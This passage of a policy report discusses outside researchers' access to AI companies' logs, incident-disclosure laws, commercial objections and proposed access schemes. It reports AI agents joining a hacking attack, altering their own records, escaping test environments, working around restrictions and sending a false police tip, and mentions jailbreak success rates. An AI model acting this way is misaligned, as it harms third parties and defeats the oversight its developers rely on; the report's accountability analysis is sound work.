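Return visits made METR's investigation much better. After METR questioned how OpenAI had put the datasets together, the company invited the team back to clarify this. When METR then pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The team learned only on this third visit that a label it had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. Researchers who receive a fixed set of files can easily make the same mistake and never find out.

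The records still left out a small part of the agents' activity. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though it describes these agents as often unreliable. Unlike the partners in Anthropic's pilot, however, METR's staff could open a transcript and check the analysis.

The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned repairs. These omissions matter by METR's own standards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would work. METR expects that to take weeks or months rather than six days.

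OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let METR quote only 30 word for word in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR also admits it knew that a damaging report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

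The investigation provides some of the totals needed to calculate a rate, but the result depends on which total is used. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in all, the share would be 2.3%. Neither figure measures how often agents misbehave for customers, who seldom give them impossible hacking tasks and a way to talk to hundreds of other agents.

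### Incidents the companies disclosed themselves

For most incidents, the public has only the company's account. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

The people affected by an incident may not hear about it for months. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

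Anthropic's first disclosure, in July, covered three break-ins. *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes them as agents escaping their test environments and attacking other companies' systems. On 9 October, Anthropic added in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

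In one of these cases, a Claude model sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company may be unaware of the problem for part of such a delay, and faster disclosure rules would not shorten that part.

None of these disclosures gives a rate of incidents per task. Embedded assessors could calculate one by counting incidents and total tasks in the same logs. Apollo may be able to do this, since it is due to examine whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use. To publish the rate, Apollo might have to reveal how much OpenAI uses its own agents, which the company could consider confidential.

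### Reports required by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the Office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

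The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would not qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this covers agents that altered their own records during a hacking test.

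The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an agent works around restrictions but does little damage, this may not count as a serious incident, even if it happens often.

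Under both laws, the reports go to authorities, and neither law gives researchers a right to see them or the logs behind them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents. The summary could show how many reports the office received, but it would not let anyone re-examine a case as METR did.

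## Commercial objections and proposals for wider access

The incident reports that California and the EU require go to officials, so AI companies still largely decide what researchers see. Companies have commercial as well as privacy reasons for keeping deployment data to themselves. Most of the commercial reasons justify limits on how researchers get the data, but few are grounds for refusing access entirely.

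### Trade secrets and rival models

Companies lose legal protection for a trade secret once it becomes public. Nicholas notes that researchers might be able to reverse engineer an AI product from its chat logs, which would undermine the company's claim to that protection. Usage figures can be valuable too. If a rival learned that use of Claude for tax returns had tripled since January, for example, it could start building a tax product before Anthropic announced one.

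OpenAI and Anthropic already publish shares of use by type of work, so they evidently don't treat figures at that level of detail as secrets. More detailed or recent figures could be sensitive, but delaying publication by six months would make them much less useful to a rival and do little harm to most research. Under EU law, commercial interests may change how a company provides data but do not automatically excuse a refusal. Nicholas adds that the FDA gets drug and device companies to share clinical trial data, and that utilities have shared data on electricity use without revealing sensitive customer information.

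There is better evidence that rivals could train on released conversations. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained Meta's LLaMA model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared through the website ShareGPT. According to Nicholas, the training cost $300 and the resulting model performed about 90% as well as GPT-4. The $300 excludes what Meta had spent on LLaMA, but the result still shows how valuable a set of good conversations can be. Each group in Anthropic's pilot studied more than three times as many conversations as the Berkeley researchers used.

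Those 70,000 conversations were already public, however, so no researcher had leaked them. Rivals can also get a model's answers by paying to use it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even ordinary API access lets outsiders use a leading model's answers to train a copy of it. Real logs would also show a rival the questions people actually ask. That is a good reason not to hand over copies, but a weak one for refusing analysis in a secure environment, where researchers can't take the text away.

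### Business customers

An AI company's best reason for refusing a particular request is a contract with a customer. If the company has promised a hospital that it will use the hospital's data only as instructed, it can't give the hospital's conversations to a researcher. Nicholas left business services out of his proposals because of the trade secrets involved.

AI companies write their standard customer contracts and could add a clause that allows aggregate research unless the customer opts out. OpenRouter already gives a discount to customers who let it classify their prompts. Researchers can also ask customers for data directly. Someone studying coding agents could ask 20 software firms for their action logs, though the firms that agreed would probably be those with the fewest embarrassing incidents.

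### Lawsuits and bad press

Companies have reason to worry about unflattering findings. Goyal and colleagues mention a wave of lawsuits over harm linked to chatbots, and a study showing that a model often encouraged self-harm could help a family suing its developer. A company that never measures the problem creates no such evidence, so the fear of lawsuits may also discourage internal research.

From the public's point of view, this is a reason for access. Companies can fairly expect research about them to be accurate, since data that left out half of Facebook's US users made the company look worse than it was. They could check drafts for errors and publish replies. Nicholas argues that they should not have final approval of papers or be able to block research for hurting their brand.

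Lawmakers could also protect researchers' working records from subpoena, as Australia does for its joint-replacement registry. They should not extend that protection to the company's own logs, because people harmed by a chatbot could then lose their best evidence.

### The cost of access

Access takes staff time as well as computing power, as Anthropic found in its pilot. How much depends on the question. Consider a researcher who wants to estimate a failure that occurs in about 5% of conversations, to within one percentage point. With the usual 95% confidence, she needs a random sample of

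1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825 conversations.

She could read them in about 91 hours at three minutes each. But if a failure occurs in one conversation in 1,000, she would need about 96,000 conversations to estimate its rate to within 0.02 percentage points. Reading those would take 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, so she would have to use software for most of it and check a sample by hand.

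Costs like these justify limiting the number of projects, and perhaps charging a fee. They hardly justify a complete refusal by a company with hundreds of millions of users, though they could seriously burden a small one.

### Help for people who misuse models

Chat logs contain successful attempts to get around a model's safety rules, known as jailbreaks. Nicholas reports that publicly available jailbreak prompts worked 70% of the time when WildChat users tried them. Someone could pose as a researcher to collect such prompts.

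A company can reasonably vet applicants, remove working jailbreaks from published results and ask researchers to delay publication while it fixes a weakness. It has less reason to hide how often jailbreaks succeed, because knowing the rate doesn't help anyone write one. The WildChat prompts were already in circulation, and people who want to misuse a model can try the prompts themselves.

### What the Center for Democracy & Technology proposed

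In 2024 Nicholas made four recommendations to companies and two to lawmakers, and companies have since partly adopted at least two. He asked AI companies to publish information about how people use their products, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now do. He also asked them to test ways of sharing data directly with researchers, and Anthropic's pilot was a cautious version of this.

Nicholas wanted outside experts to choose some of the questions in usage reports. If someone fell seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice about a disease, for example, health officials could ask how often people used that chatbot to diagnose it. He conceded that the answer would be hard to interpret, because some people would be asking out of curiosity or testing the chatbot after seeing the news. Officials would still learn whether there had been 50 such conversations or 50,000.

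He also asked AI companies for tools that let users donate their chats. He wanted social media companies to mark AI-generated posts in the data they give researchers and to let users export their conversations with built-in chatbots.

### Donation tools inside chatbots

In 2024, ChatGPT was the only one of five leading chatbots that let users download their chats. By 2025 researchers were collecting Gemini histories too. Donating chats to researchers this way is clumsy because users have to find the download option in the settings, and they may hand over years of conversations when a study needs only a few.

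Nicholas prefers a donation API. A user would pick a study, see what data the researchers would receive, and agree to share it. The chatbot would then send them the data directly, and the user could withdraw at any time. The weakness is that the company designs the tool, so it could send researchers the user's prompts without the answers, or only the last five conversations. An outside body should therefore set the minimum that a donation includes.

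A built-in tool could also reduce the bias in who donates. The company could invite 10,000 users at random and tell researchers how heavily those who declined use the product. If 800 accepted, most of them heavy users, researchers could give the light users more weight. They still couldn't correct for people who refused because of what their chats contained.

Researchers can avoid relying on the company by writing a browser extension that copies what volunteers see. But they have to update it whenever the website changes, and it doesn't work in phone apps, where they may have to record the screen instead. A company's terms can also limit what users may donate. In 2024 OpenAI let users own ChatGPT's answers, but the AI company Cohere kept the rights to its models' output, so its users might be free to donate their questions but not the replies.

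### Legal protection for researchers

Facebook defended its action against NYU's Ad Observatory partly by citing its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC replied that the settlement did not forbid the project and accused Facebook of using the agreement "as a pretext to advance other aims". Facebook also stopped an AlgorithmWatch study of Instagram, citing the GDPR. In both projects, volunteers had agreed to share their data and the software was open to inspection.

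Researchers may be unable to afford such a dispute even if they win. Nicholas notes that some abandon projects because they fear the cost of defending even a frivolous lawsuit. A safe harbour, a law that protects people from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions, would help. For AI research, the conditions could include users' consent, secure storage and a ban on re-identification. Boutopoulou also proposes a legal defence fund, which would help researchers whose right to the protection is disputed.

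Nicholas would also protect companies by making clear that they will not face privacy claims for supporting careful research. Companies that want to share data could then do so safely, and the others could no longer use the risk of such claims as an excuse. Sexual images of children, which some users generate, need separate rules because researchers who received them could face serious legal liability for holding them.

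A safe harbour has limits. It stops a company from suing a researcher, but doesn't necessarily stop the company from closing her account.

### Independent approval and who should pay

The YODA Project shows that a company can let outsiders decide who gets its data. The UK's Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, an expert group set up by the publicly funded Smart Data Research UK, wants a law to create something similar for social media. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) describes an independent intermediary that could accredit researchers and manage secure access. Platforms would deal with one organisation instead of hundreds of applicants.

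The taskforce also asked Parliament for a secure repository to hold the most sensitive platform data, according to Smart Data Research UK's *Written evidence to the House of Commons Science Innovation and Technology Committee* (2026). A public repository would let researchers avoid working on a company's computers, but storing chat logs there would create a second copy of very private material, which hackers and police might want. A system like OpenSAFELY, which needs no second copy, seems safer.

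The UK has yet to decide how to fund an intermediary. Johnson & Johnson pays for much of YODA's work, but a company that pays voluntarily can stop after an unwelcome finding. Charging researchers favours drug companies and rich universities, as NHS England's £25,000 fee may do. A compulsory levy on the largest AI companies would be a better way to cover the running costs, provided the law set the amount and the companies had no say in which projects it supported. Public grants could pay for the researchers' time, so that they did not depend on the companies they study.

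### How much access an audit needs

Computing power may be worth paying for even when a company refuses closer access. In a November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues measured how far one resource can replace another in an audit, an independent test of a model. They varied how much of the model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and the size of the auditor's own software, which they used as the measure of computing power.

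| Audit | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing |
| Did the developer swap the model's real answer for another? | 1,500 small classifiers | Seeing the model's inner layers |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four large language models | Seeing one inner layer; more queries and computing helped modestly |

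It makes sense that the number of queries mattered so much in the first audit. Suppose a lending model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. With 50 queries about each group, simple counting would give a gap of 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 19, so the auditor couldn't be sure that a gap existed. With 5,000 queries about each group, the margin falls to about two points.

An auditor might accept more queries as a substitute for seeing inside a model when testing for discrimination, but not when checking whether the developer has tampered with the answers. The exact trade-offs may not apply to frontier AI, because two of the three audits used small models that the researchers had trained themselves.

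In this study, "data" means questions the auditor asks, not conversations with real users, so the results don't show whether more queries or computing power could make up for a lack of deployment data. Goyal and colleagues suggest that others could extend their method to logs.

### Bills in the United States

The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025) is the closest American equivalent to Article 40. Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy reintroduced the bill in December 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has stalled.

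Under an earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022), the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, would judge each proposal's scientific merit, and the FTC would set the privacy and security rules. The platform would then have to provide the data, but it could appeal if it was unable to supply them, if sharing them would seriously endanger security or privacy, or if the safeguards were too weak.

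Companies could not appeal on the ground of trade secrets, though in the EU they can seek an amendment on that ground. Instead, the FTC would have checked every paper for trade secrets and personal information before publication. This would have given researchers more data but made publication depend on a government agency. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that the FTC already faces accusations of politicisation. An agency under political pressure could delay an awkward paper by checking it slowly.

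The 2022 bill would not have covered ChatGPT, because it applied to services with at least 50 million monthly American users that mainly let people interact with one another's posts and show them advertising. It might have covered a chatbot built into X or Facebook as part of the platform. The bill excluded private messages "between users", but that exclusion arguably would not apply to messages to a bot. The current version also seems to be about social media, the only kind of service mentioned in the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). However, this version would protect researchers who automatically collect public information from platforms, if they followed privacy rules.

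Other bills do cover AI companies. In December 2025, Coons and three other senators wrote to eight of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, to demand more openness about the risks of their chatbots, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the same four senators introduced a bill in September 2026 that would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies.

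The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Congress.wiki's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* dates to March, would also rely on disclosure. According to a press release carried by Capitol Releases, it would require companies to describe their training data and state whether they collect data from people who use their models. Users could find out that a company keeps their chats, but researchers couldn't learn what those chats contain or investigate questions that the required disclosures don't cover.

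In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to require independent audits of advanced AI, because companies can limit what they share voluntarily. Audits could help reveal how agents misbehave during development, but they would not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use unless a law also gave auditors access to customers' records.

### The UK's unused powers

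The UK is further ahead than the United States because Parliament has already passed the main law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets the government create a system of researcher access for studying online safety. The government had yet to consult on how to use that power when the taskforce published its final report on 9 September 2026.

Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, says the taskforce wants three routes to develop at different speeds. Clearer guidance on scraping public posts could come first, followed by a safe harbour. Data donation would move from one-off downloads to a standard, continuous service. The intermediary would take longest and would handle data that researchers can't get through scraping or donation. She also warns that a legal right is of little use to small universities and charities without lawyers and technical staff, a problem already seen with Article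 40.

It is unclear whether any of this will cover chatbots. Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce* lists social media, messaging apps, forums, livestreaming and "other regulated digital services" in the taskforce's remit. Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* includes social media, search and pornography among the services regulated under the UK's Online Safety Act. A chatbot that searches the web could arguably count as a search service, as ChatGPT does in the EU, but ordinary chat might again fall outside the rules.

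MLex's *Tech platforms facing fresh UK online safety legislation, govt says* reports that the UK government has promised tougher legislation for chatbots. The government could settle whether the researcher access scheme covers chatbots by naming them when it sets up the scheme.

### The case against compulsory access

People may tell a chatbot less if they think strangers will read it. Nicholas accepts that this could put them off beneficial uses, such as asking about a symptom they are too embarrassed to mention to a doctor. A compulsory scheme makes the problem worse in one respect, because users can't avoid sharing their conversations by choosing a company that promises never to share them. Lawmakers could let users opt out of any study in which a person reads their conversations. Researchers would lose some of the most sensitive cases, but the company could at least report how many people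 had opted out.

A second fear is that the state will use research to gain access to private chats. The 2022 American bill barred every government body from seeking the data from researchers, and excluded researchers who worked with police or intelligence agencies. It couldn't remove the risk entirely, since the authorities can still seek the data from the company. Research increases the risk most when it creates new copies, keeps records for longer or links one person's chats over many months, but researchers need those links to study how chatbots affect people over time.

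Compulsory access would also be hard on small firms, which may have no privacy lawyers and no staff to prepare the data. The EU and American proposals address this by exempting services with fewer than 45 or 50 million users. But size is a poor guide to risk. The senators also sent their letters about children to Luka, which makes the AI companion Replika. A companion app with two million lonely users may deserve more study than a search tool with 60 million users. A law could require small, high-risk services to answer a few standard questions and have the intermediary do the technical work.

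If researchers had a right to this data, some would produce bad studies. A careless researcher could rely on a faulty classifier and announce that a chatbot endangers millions of people, and most readers could not check the claim. Scientific review before approval would prevent some of these studies, as would a public log of every analysis, like OpenSAFELY's. But reviewers can be too cautious and might reject an unusual question that would have turned out to be important.

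Even good studies may not lead to change. Nicholas cites scholars who argue that transparency often fails because nobody with power acts on it, which leaves oversight to watchdog groups with little money. Australia's hip registry could publish a failure rate but had no power to order a recall. Researchers who found that a chatbot was dangerous would likewise need an authority that could make the company fix it.
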